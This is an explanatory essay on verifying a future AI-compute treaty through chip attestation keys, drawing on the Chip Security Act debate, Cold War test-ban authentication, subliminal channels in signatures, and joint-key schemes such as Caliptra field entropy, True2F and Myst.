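Both states can support the pings with physical checks. They can monitor the supply chain together, have inspectors confirm the hardware when technicians install it, and then use cameras to watch for tampering. Harack and colleagues think that inspectors would pose little risk to secrets, because walking through a data centre would show them little beyond the building, machines and cables they came to see. But there are millions of AI chips, too many for inspectors to keep revisiting them all. Harack and colleagues propose that inspectors check everything once, then return for repairs, random samples and sites that the Verifier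 asks to see.

These checks make it harder to remove, swap or alter a chip but, like the joint list of public keys, they can't reveal that a key has been copied. Harack and colleagues mention a way to identify chips without a key, which is to put glitter glue on each chip and photograph the pattern. This only works when an inspector visits, but it leaves no secret for an official at the key-loading site to copy.

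Frequent digital checks may also reveal where a chip is, which is a serious problem if it belongs to an army. Harack and colleagues suggest that a state could publicly take responsibility for a chip without disclosing its exact location.

### The dispute over the H20

China has already expressed some of the Prover's fears. At the end of July 2025, its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules (discussed in the security blog post *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). About eleven weeks earlier, members of the US Congress had introduced a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

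NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors that would let anyone access or control them. When a separate report alleged that American officials were hiding trackers in shipments of AI chips, the company said it doesn't install any in its products, according to Windows Central's *We don't install secret tracking devices in our products*. That answer covers only what NVIDIA itself does, and an official could put a tracker in a crate without telling the company.

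NVIDIA has good commercial reasons to tell the truth, and China may have wanted to push its companies towards domestic chips whether or not it believed the accusation. But China's fear is reasonable even if the H20 has nothing hidden in it. NVIDIA can't prove that about a chip with billions of transistors, and its denial in 2025 wouldn't stop a government from demanding a change in 2027.

### The Chip Security Act

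Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the bill, the Chip Security Act, in the House on May 15, 2025, to address chip smuggling into China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), is that within a year of the bill becoming law, the US Commerce Department must ensure that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. The department can choose to require software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. "Periodic" audits at the buyer's site would be enough. Rehman, who has no experience in law, objects that unless audits are random or at very short notice, a company can move incriminating items before the auditors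 arrive.

A location ping would be harder to evade. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how it works. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. Since no signal travels faster than light,

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret, because a smuggler with a copy could ship the chip to Shanghai and leave a laptop in Malaysia to answer in its place.

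The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also want proof that the technology works on a global scale before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that nobody can prove this until companies deploy the technology, and that prototypes already run on H100s. Reuters reported in 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips. But Google does this in its own data centres, where nobody is trying to deceive it about where the chips are.

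Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a cosponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA was less doubtful in private. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on November 12, 2026, he said the company's representatives reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they "never put anything in writing". NVIDIA didn't respond to requests to confirm this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), so the account comes only from a politician with an interest in the bill. It is still plausible, because NVIDIA announced software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and confirmed that it could indicate which country a chip was in.

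NVIDIA has since begun requiring specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to prove where their chips are, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, November 30, 2026). This makes it hard for the industry to argue that location checks are impossible, though it can still argue that a determined smuggler might defeat them.

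NVIDIA also argued in October that smuggling is "a drop in the bucket" beside the computing power China already has. Epoch AI's median estimate, that smuggled chips provide a third of China's total computing power, contradicts this. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino 2026) reports that in early December, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang admitted to Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, but maintained that NVIDIA hadn't known.

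The bill is now close to becoming law. On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three chip measures, and the House could vote within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). One of the three is the Chip Security Act (Techkoll, 2026, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*). Another, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips in the class of NVIDIA's Blackwell for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

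### Enforcing an export rule and verifying a treaty

Location checks under the Chip Security Act would resemble treaty verification because officials would rely on a key inside a distant chip. But the United States would be enforcing its own rule on chips from its own supplier, and it would be checking on the buyer. If NVIDIA keeps a copy of every key, American officials lose little, provided that smugglers don't get the copies from NVIDIA or steal them. The officials also don't need to convince China that the results are right, because they can respond without its agreement, for example by refusing further licences.

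In a treaty, both states have to accept the same evidence. The Verifier needs to know that the Prover can't forge a report of compliance, and the Prover needs to know that the Verifier can't forge a report of a breach. A copy of the key at NVIDIA may be acceptable for export enforcement but still make a treaty unworkable. Even if enforcement under the Chip Security Act caught every smuggler, that wouldn't show that China could trust an NVIDIA chip.

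The draft bill may make China trust American chips less. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the bill avoids mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. But American courts and officials would decide what counts as due process, so this is unlikely to reassure Beijing. Foster also plans a stricter bill next year, which would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect. If Congress passed that bill and applied it to chips sold in China, the United States could cut them off by withholding licences.

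Chinese companies could respond by buying more chips from Huawei. That would ease their government's fear of American shutdowns and forged breaches. But in a future agreement, the United States would then have to rely on keys that a Chinese manufacturer had put into the chips.

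## How test-ban monitoring handled keys on the other side's territory

American engineers worked on a similar problem in the early 1970s, when the United States wanted a way to check whether the Soviet Union would obey a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. An underground explosion shakes the ground like a small earthquake, so Sandia National Laboratories, which helps develop American nuclear weapons, designed seismic stations for Soviet soil. The United States would own the stations, but the Soviet Union would control the land around them and the route by which the data left.

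Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, called the state with the station on its soil the "host" and the state that relied on the station's data the "monitor". The host corresponds to the Prover and the monitor to the Verifier. Simmons explains in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* that the monitor had to know that the host couldn't send false readings in the station's name, and that the host had to be able to read everything the station sent. Otherwise, the monitor could have used the station to send home information that the treaty didn't allow.

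Protecting the seismometers was fairly easy. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, the plan was to put them in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. The seismometers would record the vibration from any attempt to dig them out. Deciding who should have the key that authenticated the data was harder.

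### A key disclosed after the message

In 1972, nobody had published a method of public-key cryptography. The available methods used the same secret key to authenticate a message and to check it. The Soviets could forge readings if they had the key, but without it they couldn't check that an encrypted message contained only seismic data.

Simmons and two colleagues, Stewart and Stokes, found a compromise that year. The station would send its readings unencrypted, followed by a short check value called an authenticator. American banks later used a very similar method for electronic payments, which divides the data into blocks of 64 bits and computes

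cᵢ = E(K; mᵢ ⊕ cᵢ₋₁)

Here mᵢ is a block of data, K is the secret key, and ⊕ adds two blocks bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. Each result goes into the calculation for the next block, and the last result is the authenticator. The authenticator depends on every bit of the data, so a forger who changed one reading would need a new one. Without K, the forger would have a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of guessing it.

The Soviets could read the data at once, but the authenticator would look like random bits to them. The station could have put 64 bits of stolen information there instead. So the Americans would hand over the key K after the message was sent, and the Soviets would repeat the calculation. If the result matched, the authenticator was genuine. The Soviets couldn't use the old key to forge messages, because the station would already be using a new one.

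The Americans couldn't easily cheat by handing over a false key, because they would have had to find one that turned the published readings into the bits they had already sent. Simmons points out that the Soviets would have had to solve the same problem to forge a reading, so each side trusted the system for the same reason.

The weakness was that the host would discover a hidden message only after the message had left the country. Sandia could shorten this delay by using a separate key for each short block of data and releasing each key after a signal had travelled to the monitor and back by satellite. If Sandia had released a key any earlier, the host could have held back the block and used the key to forge a replacement. Some delay was therefore unavoidable, and it left the host with slightly more of the risk than the monitor.

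### A message the host can read but not forge

Public-key cryptography removed the delay. The station would hold a private key and use it to encrypt its readings together with the station's number, the date, the time and a message number. The Soviets would have the public key, which decrypts messages but can't create them. They could briefly hold each message, decrypt it, and release it only if it contained what they expected. If anyone tampered with the equipment, it would erase the private key.

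The monitor recognises a genuine message by the parts it already knows. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives the example of a message with 48 bits of data followed by 16 zeros. A forger without the private key can only send 64 random bits, which have a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to something that ends in 16 zeros. More zeros would make forgery harder.

Sandia still recommended public-key methods for the worldwide network of stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* proposes them for any system in which many countries check the data. With a shared secret key, every country that could check the data could also forge it. Herrington reports in *Data surety demonstrations* that Sandia showed authentication hardware could work in existing stations as well as new ones.

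But the United States would still know the private key in its own station, so it could fabricate a recording of a Soviet test, and the Soviets could dismiss a genuine recording as a forgery. Whether this mattered depended on what the United States meant to do with the evidence. After the Soviet Union broke a moratorium on testing in 1961, the United States resumed atmospheric tests in 1962. To respond like that, it only had to convince itself that the Soviets had tested. To persuade the United Nations, it needed evidence that it couldn't have forged.

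### A key nobody knows, or several keys

One solution was to ensure that nobody knew the key. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that either side could disown a signed message by claiming that the official in charge of the key had defected. Both sides therefore had to seal the station and then let it generate its own key. A chip could likewise generate its key while inspectors from both states watch.

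Whichever side built the station, the other would still suspect hidden functions. Several proposals borrowed the method two children use to share a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. One state builds a batch of devices, and the other picks some to take apart before the rest go into service. If the builder rigs one of 20 devices and the other state dismantles 19, the rigged one has a 1 in 20 chance of escaping inspection. The method works only if the people who take the devices apart can recognise a hidden function.

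Simmons's group also considered making a single key from three secret numbers, one each from the host, the monitor and an arbiter such as an international body. None of them would know the combined key. The logic was sound, but the group dropped the idea because the three parties would not all trust the equipment that combined the numbers.

They settled on three separate keys. Each party would build its own box, with its own private key, and the data would pass through all three. In simplified form:

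message = E(A; E(H; E(M; data)))

M, H and A are the private keys of the monitor, the host and the arbiter. Each party has all the public keys, so it can remove the layers and read the data. The parties can use different encryption methods.

Suppose the station records a forbidden test, and the Soviets publish their private key and claim the message is a forgery. The Americans could then make two of the three layers but not the arbiter's, so the Soviet claim fails unless the arbiter helped the Americans. If the arbiter conspired with the Soviets instead, the two of them couldn't make the American layer, so they couldn't deceive the Americans. At worst, the Americans would know the truth but be unable to prove it to anyone else, as was normally the case when the station held only their own key.

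Simmons described the finished method in his 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. Each party has to trust only the part it contributed, and a forgery can go undetected only if all the parties collude. After nearly two decades of work, he considered this "a complete technical solution".

This solution doesn't require any key to be secret from its maker. The Americans can know everything about the American box, because one key out of three isn't enough to forge a message. This suggests that two states might be able to use chips from a manufacturer that knows the chips' keys, as long as they never accept that manufacturer's signature on its own.

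### How Simmons found the hidden bits

The host was confident because it decrypted each message and found nothing extra in it. While looking at a plan for counting missiles, Simmons realised that this check wasn't enough.

When the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons, each needed a way to count the other's missiles. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a method the United States was considering in 1978 that would show the Soviets how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos, but not which silos they were in. Trucks would move 100 missiles among the silos at random, so a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000 silos to be sure of hitting the missiles.

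The United States was now the host. A Soviet sensor in each silo would detect whether a missile was there and sign a one-bit answer. The Americans would pass the signed answers to Moscow without revealing which silo each came from. More than 100 positive answers would mean the United States was cheating. The Americans could read the answers but couldn't forge the signatures.

Simmons found that the signature could carry extra bits. Ten are enough to identify one silo among 1,000, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At first he could hide only a couple of bits, but even with two, the Soviets could have learned which quarter of the field an answer came from. With all ten, they could have aimed at 100 silos instead of 1,000, so a measure meant to build trust would have made a first strike easier.

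His simplest example uses an encryption method in which two private keys match the same public key. The sender encrypts the reading with one private key to send a 0 or with the other to send a 1. The host decrypts the message with the public key, finds the expected reading in either case, and lets it through. The receiver, who knows both private keys, encrypts the reading with each to see which one the sender used.

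In this example, the hidden bit makes forgery slightly easier. With 16 zeros as the sign of a genuine message, there are now twice as many acceptable encrypted messages, so a random one passes once in 32,768 attempts instead of once in 65,536. Simmons then showed that some digital signatures have room for hidden data at no such cost. The sender puts a secret message in place of the signature's random number, and a receiver who knows the private key can solve for it. (One of the two signature schemes in his paper lasted only a week after he presented it, before the mathematician John Pollard broke it. The other is an ancestor of methods still in use.)

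The same trick works with ECDSA, the elliptic-curve method in which a chip can leak its private key d. If the manufacturer already has d, it can rearrange the signing formula the other way and recover the number k that the chip was supposed to choose at random:

k = (h + r·d) / s

A rigged chip could therefore send about 32 bytes of the Prover's data in every signature. If 10,000 chips each signed one report a minute, a Verifier who was working with the manufacturer and had copies of the chips' keys could use its own checks to spy on the Prover, collecting about 460 megabytes a day.

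The National Security Agency, which had helped to develop the missile plan, accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it was easy to prevent, according to ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018). The United States never carried out the plan, and Simmons gave its high cost as the reason. Some details of the story are uncertain. Simmons wrote one account about 20 years later, partly from notes he no longer understood. ScienceBlogs links the figure of 100 missiles to SALT II, but a reader objected that the treaty didn't require any cuts to Minuteman missiles, and Simmons may have confused them with the newer MX missile. The hidden channel itself isn't in doubt, because anyone can check the mathematics he published.

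In 1983, Simmons restated the problem as a story about two prisoners. They are accomplices in separate cells and can communicate only through messages that the warden's agents carry. The warden permits this because he hopes to fool one of them with a forged message, but he insists on reading everything. The prisoners accept, provided they can authenticate their messages. They then use the authentication to hide an escape plan, and the warden sees only harmless text.

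This became known as the prisoners' problem. It applies whenever someone inspects signed messages between two parties who may be working together. In a data centre, the Prover would be the warden, and the prisoners would be a rigged chip and the manufacturer or government it secretly serves.

### From a borehole to a data centre

Two states could adapt the three boxes for AI chips by each placing its own signing device on the line that carries attestations out of the data centre. The Verifier couldn't invent a report afterwards, because the report would lack the signature of the Prover's device, and the Prover couldn't disown a report that its own device had signed. This would address much of the Prover's fear of false evidence, even if the manufacturer had kept every chip's key.

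Simmons's 1988 solution would do less for the Verifier, because it assumes that the sensor can be trusted and that the only danger is somebody altering or inventing data afterwards. This is reasonable for a seismometer, which measures movement in the ground that stations elsewhere can also detect. An attestation describes what is happening inside the chip, which only the chip's own circuits can observe. If a Prover with a copied key sent a forged report from a laptop, the two states' devices would sign it as they would a genuine one.

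The sensors were also simple enough for engineers from both sides to build their own boxes and take apart the other side's. AI processors are far too complex for that, and neither state can add its own box inside a finished chip, so any extra signature has to come from outside the chip.

A seismic station produced about 100 million bits a day, or 12.5 megabytes, and the host could hold back each message and read it. Attestations are small enough to handle the same way. But a data centre also has to send out its ordinary work, which may include huge amounts of text, pictures and computer code. A chip with no hidden channel in its signatures could have one in this output instead, and no inspector could predict exactly what the output should be if nothing were hidden in it.

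Concrete isn't an option for machines that need cooling and repairs. Sandia's newer monitoring devices rely on a sealed case instead. In *CoCIM Data Authentication* (2019), Brotz describes a design that signs all data at the source, numbers every message so that a missing one is noticeable, and destroys its private key if someone opens the case. Such a case is much easier to fit around a small sensor than around thousands of servers that technicians have to reach. Keeping a key secret is hard even in a small device. In *Authentication Without Secrets*, also from Sandia, Pierson and Robertson argue that keeping a secret in one part of a component is much harder than protecting the component from alteration.

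The Soviets also knew that the treaty sensor's maker, the United States, was the other party to the treaty, and the designers could plan for that. A chip manufacturer is officially neutral, so to use Simmons's method safely, each state would have to assume that the manufacturer is secretly working for the other.

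## Keys that several parties make together

Simmons's group gave up on a single key made from three secret numbers because the parties would not all have trusted the equipment that combined them. Later methods avoid this problem by having a chip combine the numbers in a way the other parties can check from its public key, or by having several chips each keep one number and sign together without ever combining them. Either method could help achieve Bellemare's goal for future secure processors, a root key that no party knows "before, during or after generation time".

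### Mixing two random numbers

Suppose a chip generates a random number, a, and an inspector who visits the data centre loads another, b. The chip then computes

key = KDF(a, b)

A manufacturer that rigged the generator may be able to predict a, but it can't calculate the key without b. The inspector has b but not a. The key therefore stays secret unless the manufacturer and the inspector cooperate or somebody steals from both.

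When two states are rivals, it matters who the inspector works for. If an American inspector loads b into an NVIDIA chip in Shanghai, China gains little, because the American government might get a from NVIDIA and b from its own inspector. China would also have to load its own number. With three numbers in the mixture, each state can protect itself by choosing its number well and letting nobody copy it.

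But nobody outside the chip can tell whether it used b, because the public key it returns looks random either way. A rigged chip could discard b and use a key that the manufacturer can predict.

Public-key arithmetic solves this. Many signature methods start from a public number, g. The private key is a number x, and the public key is gˣ, which is g multiplied by itself x times, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. (Elliptic-curve methods do the same thing with points, so gˣ corresponds to d·G in the earlier formulas.) If the chip's random number is x₁ and the inspector's is x₂, the private key is their sum and the public key is a product:

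x = x₁ + x₂

gˣ = gˣ¹ · gˣ²

The chip sends gˣ¹, which doesn't reveal x₁. The inspector multiplies it by gˣ² to get the public key the chip should now have, then asks the chip to sign a nonce. If the chip left out x₂, its signature won't verify under that key.

For example, let g be 2 and the fixed number be 23. The remainders of the powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps, so private keys wrap around at 11, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. The chip picks 4 and sends 2⁴ = 16. The inspector picks 9 and sends 6, the remainder when 2⁹ = 512 is divided by 23. Multiplying the two gives 16 · 6 = 96, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the public key is 4. The chip adds 4 and 9 to get 13, which wraps around to a private key of 2, and 2² = 4 matches the public key.

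### Why the chip must not speak last

Now suppose the inspector reveals the 9 before the chip has sent anything. The manufacturer wants the private key to be 5, a value it can predict from the serial number. The chip subtracts 9 from 5 to get −4, or 7 when counting in elevens, and uses 7 in place of a random number. It sends 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13. The inspector computes 13 · 6 = 78, which leaves 9, the public key for 5. Every check therefore succeeds, even though the manufacturer knows the private key.

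Hiding the inspector's number, 9, and revealing only its public half, 6, wouldn't help. The chip could still choose the final public key without learning the inspector's number. If it wants that key to be 9 as well, it divides 9 by 6 and sends the result, which is again 13.

The opposite order is less dangerous but still unfair. If the chip sends gˣ¹ and the inspector then chooses x₂, the inspector can't find the private key, but can try many values of x₂ until the public key has a chosen pattern.

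The usual remedy is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The inspector picks x₂ and some random padding, r, and sends only their hash:

c = H(x₂, r)

The hash doesn't reveal x₂, and the inspector can't later find a different number that fits it. The exchange then goes like this:

1. The inspector sends c.
2. The chip picks x₁ and sends gˣ¹.
3. The inspector reveals x₂ and r.
4. The chip checks them against c and adds x₂ to x₁.

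The chip doesn't need to make a separate commitment, because gˣ¹ already fixes x₁ before the chip sees x₂. But if the participants exchange only public halves, all of them have to commit before anyone reveals theirs. Otherwise, whoever reveals last could use the division trick.

### Caliptra: randomness added after delivery

Caliptra, the open-source security block, is the existing design closest to an AI processor, because its developers intend it for data-centre chips, including graphics processors. Besides the secret that the chip receives at the factory, it can store "field entropy", random bits that the owner adds after delivery.

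CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the main specification from the consortium that maintains the design, allows the factory to create its secret with the chip's own random number generator, with an outside machine, or by combining the two. Combining them mixes two numbers, but both come from inside the factory. The owner may also add field entropy by filling one or both of two further sets of one-time fuses, which hold 16 bytes each.

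At each cold start, the chip uses a keyed hash to mix the field entropy with a number derived from the factory secret:

owner secret = HMAC(number from the factory secret, field entropy)

The chip derives two signing key pairs from the owner secret, one with an elliptic curve and one with a post-quantum method, according to the start-up code's specification in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*. The chip's original factory key signs certificates for these new keys.

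A thief who copied the factory secret before the chip was delivered can't calculate the new keys without the field entropy, but can still calculate the factory key and use it to certify an invented owner key. CHIPS Alliance therefore expects owners to register the new public key when the chip arrives and to reject any other afterwards, even one certified with the factory key. During registration, the owner also has to be sure that the answers come from the chip in the room and not from an impostor on the network. Inspectors who record public keys at installation could make this check during the same visit.

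This requires only 32 bytes of fuses, one command, a restart and a short extra calculation at each cold start. Signing takes no longer than before. CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* describes one hazard. Some chips store a record of who owns them, protected with a key derived from the owner secret. If the record isn't updated when the field entropy changes, the chip may stop working.

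Field entropy is a good defence against a factory that kept copies of its secrets, but it is much weaker against a malicious manufacturer, for two reasons. The first is that the manufacturer may be able to predict the random bits. Only Caliptra's own firmware can burn them into the fuses. It does so on command, but the published procedure has no step in which the owner supplies a number. If the bits come from the chip's random number generator, a manufacturer that rigged the generator can predict them. Anyone can read Caliptra's digital design, but according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, the physical noise source lies outside it, so the company that builds the chip has to provide the source.

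The other reason is that Caliptra mixes the numbers with a hash. A new public key after the restart shows that something changed, but even an owner who chose the bits could not tell from the key whether the chip had used them.

Anyone who reads the fuses after the owner has filled them, for example when a chip goes back for repair, gets both ingredients of the key. If a version of the firmware let them supply the bits, two states might want to fill one slot each, but they would then have no slot left for a replacement if they later suspected a leak.

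### True2F: a token that its host can check

*True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2018) describes a login token meant to be safe to use even if the manufacturer of its chip is malicious. The token is a small USB device that proves who a user is by signing a challenge from a website. The user's browser sits between the token and the website, so it can check everything the token sends. The browser is meant to detect a rigged token without learning the token's private key.

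The browser and the token first make a master key together, using the four-step exchange above with the browser in the inspector's place. The token ends up with the private key, x, and the browser with the public key, gˣ.

The token needs a separate key for each website, and a rigged token could choose predictable ones. To prevent this, the token must calculate a number, y, for each site, using a function that also produces a proof that y is the only correct answer. The private key for the site is x·y, and the public key is (gˣ)ʸ, which the browser can calculate and compare with the key the token sends.

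AI chips that derive new attestation keys after some firmware updates, as the H100 does, would need something similar. Even if inspectors had helped to make a rigged chip's hardware unique key, the chip could use that key to certify an attestation key that the manufacturer can predict. The certificate would be valid, and with ordinary one-way derivation the inspectors couldn't check where the attestation key came from.

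True2F also guards against a chip leaking secrets through its signatures. A chip can do this by hiding information in k, the random number behind each ECDSA signature. In True2F, the browser and the token make a new k together for every signature. The token gets k, and the browser gets only gᵏ. The browser can calculate from the signature which gᵏ the token used, and reject the signature if the value is wrong. Anyone can turn an ECDSA signature into a second, equally valid one, so the token could still leak a bit by choosing which of the two to send. To prevent this, the browser picks one of them at random. The website receives an ordinary signature, so it doesn't have to change anything.

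Dauterman and colleagues ran this on a type of token used by Google employees. They changed the firmware but not the hardware.

| Task | Ordinary token | True2F |
|---|---|---|
| Registering with a website (token and local software) | 64 ms | 109 ms |
| Logging in (token and local software) | 23 ms | 57 ms |
| Logging in (whole request, including the browser) | 147 ms | 171 ms |

The token's processor runs at only 24 megahertz, so the extra work would barely slow an AI chip that signs a report every minute. The firmware and stored data grew from 70 to 85 kilobytes.

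An attacker has to compromise both a True2F token and the user's computer to get the key through the token's messages. In a data centre, a small checking computer between the AI chip and the network would take the browser's role. Each state would want its own checker, because a state that controlled the only one could let a rigged chip's leaks through, or give the checker's half of the key to a friendly manufacturer. True2F has only one checker, so the protocol would need to be extended to two.

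The design also depends on the arithmetic of ECDSA. Dauterman and colleagues left post-quantum signatures for future work, and a chip that used them would need a new version of the checks. They also note that a browser rejecting a token can't prove to anyone else that the token misbehaved. A user can buy another token, but if an American checker rejected a chip in China, each government could accuse the other of causing the failure.

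### Myst: one key spread over three chips

A True2F token still holds the whole private key, so any leak that the browser misses can expose it. In *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017) describe Myst, a system in which no chip ever has the whole key. They built a circuit board with 120 smart-card chips, like those in bank cards, and divided them into 40 groups. The three chips in each group come from different manufacturers.

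To make a key, a group does the following:

1. Each chip picks a secret number, computes its public half and sends the others a hash of that public half.
2. When all the hashes have arrived, the chips reveal their public halves.
3. Each chip checks the public halves against the hashes and stops if one doesn't match.
4. The chips combine the public halves into one public key for the group.

The private key is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, but nobody ever adds the three numbers up. The chips can still sign because Myst uses a version of the Schnorr signature, which involves only multiplication and addition. For each message, chip i has a random number, rᵢ. A hash of the message and the combined public half of the random numbers gives a number e, which is the same for all the chips. Each chip then returns

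sᵢ = rᵢ − xᵢ·e

and the computer that requested the signature adds the three results.

Counting in elevens again, let the secret numbers be 4, 9 and 3, let the random numbers be 2, 6 and 1, and let e be 3. The first chip returns 2 − 12 = −10, which is 1. The second returns 6 − 27 = −21, also 1, and the third returns 1 − 9 = −8, which is 3. The three results add up to 5. A single chip with the whole key would have x = 16, which is 5, and r = 9, and would compute 9 − 15 = −6, which is also 5. The three chips therefore produce the same signature without the private key, x = 5, ever existing anywhere.

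(A chip must never use the same random number for two different messages. Anyone who saw both results could subtract one from the other and solve for the chip's secret number, so Myst's chips refuse to repeat a round.)

A rigged chip can leak its secret number or choose one that its manufacturer can predict, but that number is useless without the other two. Myst stays secure even if all three chips are rigged, provided that the people who rigged them don't all work together. This makes it especially suitable for rivals such as the United States and China. Each might rig the chip it supplies, but neither could sign alone, and they would have little reason to share their numbers.

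Making a key with three chips takes 303 milliseconds longer than with one, and each further chip adds about 90. Signing takes about 517 milliseconds however many chips are in the group, because the chips work at the same time. The system can prepare the random numbers in advance, which takes another 169 milliseconds per signature. With all 40 groups working, the board produces 77 signatures a second. If 10,000 AI chips each needed one signature a minute, they would need 167 a second in total, which would require three boards.

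### One in ten, or one in a thousand

Mavroudis and colleagues give a simple formula for the benefit of using more suppliers. If an attacker has probability p of compromising each chip, and the chips are independent, then

probability that a group of k chips is secure = 1 − pᵏ

Suppose two rival states and a third country each supply one chip. If an outside attacker has a 0.1 chance of compromising each chip, the chance of compromising all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The system's cost grows in proportion to the number of chips, but in this example each added chip makes the attacker ten times less likely to succeed.

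The two rivals, however, are better placed than an outsider, because each made one of the chips. A state that rigged its own chip needs only the other two, so its chance is 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If it also controls the third country's supplier, the chance rises to 0.1, the same as for a single chip. Both states therefore have good reason to care who the third supplier is.

A group can also share out its key so that any two of the three chips can sign. The system then keeps working if one breaks, but an attacker needs only two chips as well:

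| Who wants the key | All three chips needed | Any two chips enough |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| A state that made one chip | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| A state that made one chip and controls the third country's | 0.1 | 1 |

The 0.19 is the chance of compromising at least one of the two remaining chips (1 − 0.9²). For two rivals, the two-out-of-three version is therefore less secure than a single chip from a neutral country, which a rival would have a 0.1 chance of compromising.

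None of these probabilities was measured. Mavroudis and colleagues acknowledge that companies that buy finished chips can't easily estimate p, because they don't know enough about how the chips were made.

The independence of the chips matters more than the exact value of p. Suppose that all three suppliers use the same design software, and that there is a 1% chance that somebody has rigged it to weaken the random number generator of every chip it helps to design. The chance that all three chips are compromised is then

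0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

This is eleven times the original figure, and adding more chips hardly reduces it. Ten chips designed with the same software would still have a 1% chance of failing together. If the whole 10% risk came from a shared foundry, three chips would be no safer than one.

Shared parts have caused failures of this kind by accident. Dauterman and colleagues cite a design flaw in Infineon's cryptographic chips that left critical weaknesses in millions of passports, laptops, login tokens and other devices. Someone who bought three devices from different brands to spread the risk might still have had an Infineon chip in each one.

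Mavroudis and colleagues therefore require separate foundries and separate design houses. If one company designs all the chips, Myst protects only against changes made during fabrication. Three leading AI processors wouldn't meet the foundry requirement if TSMC made all of them. But a signing chip doesn't have to be advanced, and several smart-card makers, including NXP, STMicroelectronics and Samsung, have their own factories.

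The chips in a group also run the same program, which Mavroudis and colleagues assume is correct. They suggest loading it either at the factories or at a separate trusted site. The chips generate their numbers after the program is loaded, so the site wouldn't handle any secrets, and two states could load the program together while watching each other. The chips would still share a signature algorithm, so a mathematical attack on it would defeat all three suppliers' chips at once.

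### What the checks miss

Joint generation prevents a malicious manufacturer from choosing the key, but the finished key may still leak. Dauterman and colleagues list several ways this could happen that True2F does not prevent.

A chip can leak its key through the timing of its replies. If it replies slightly early for a 0 and slightly late for a 1, it can send a 256-bit key in 256 replies. The checker can prevent this by holding every reply until a fixed time has passed. Dauterman and colleagues give five seconds as an example. This would work for ordinary attestations but not for location checks, which depend on the round-trip time. A five-second reply shows only that the chip is within 750,000 kilometres, about twice the distance to the Moon.

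A chip can also leak information by failing to answer. If the owner discards the chip the first time it fails, only the timing of that failure carries information, about log₂(T + 1) bits over T requests, or 10 bits in 1,000 requests. An operator with thousands of expensive AI processors can't discard one every time a report goes missing. If the checker tolerates failures and outsiders can see them, each request can leak up to one bit, and 256 requests are again enough to leak the key.

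A radio transmitter hidden in the device would bypass the checker, and so would a secret command that makes the chip output its key when someone connects to it directly. A thief would have to steal a login token to use such a command, but the Prover's technicians can reach their own chips every day. The two states would need seals or cameras to keep the checker in place, and a way to inspect the circuits for the secret command.

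Myst is better protected against leaks but easier to stop, because any one chip can block its group when all three have to sign. Having 40 groups helps when chips wear out, but it doesn't help much against a supplier that wants to stop the system, because that supplier has chips in every group and could switch them all off at once. A Prover might do this while training a forbidden model and blame a fault. The Verifier would notice that the reports had stopped but wouldn't know why.

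| What a rigged chip does | Do the protocols catch it? | What inspectors would have to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the other party's random number | Yes, in True2F and Myst; no, with Caliptra's field entropy | In Caliptra, whether the circuits really mix in the field entropy |
| Hides the key in its signatures | True2F blocks it; in Myst one chip can leak only its own share | In Caliptra, a hidden function in the signing circuit |
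| Leaks through timing or refusals | Partly, if the checker delays replies and the owner replaces chips that fail | A circuit that changes the timing |
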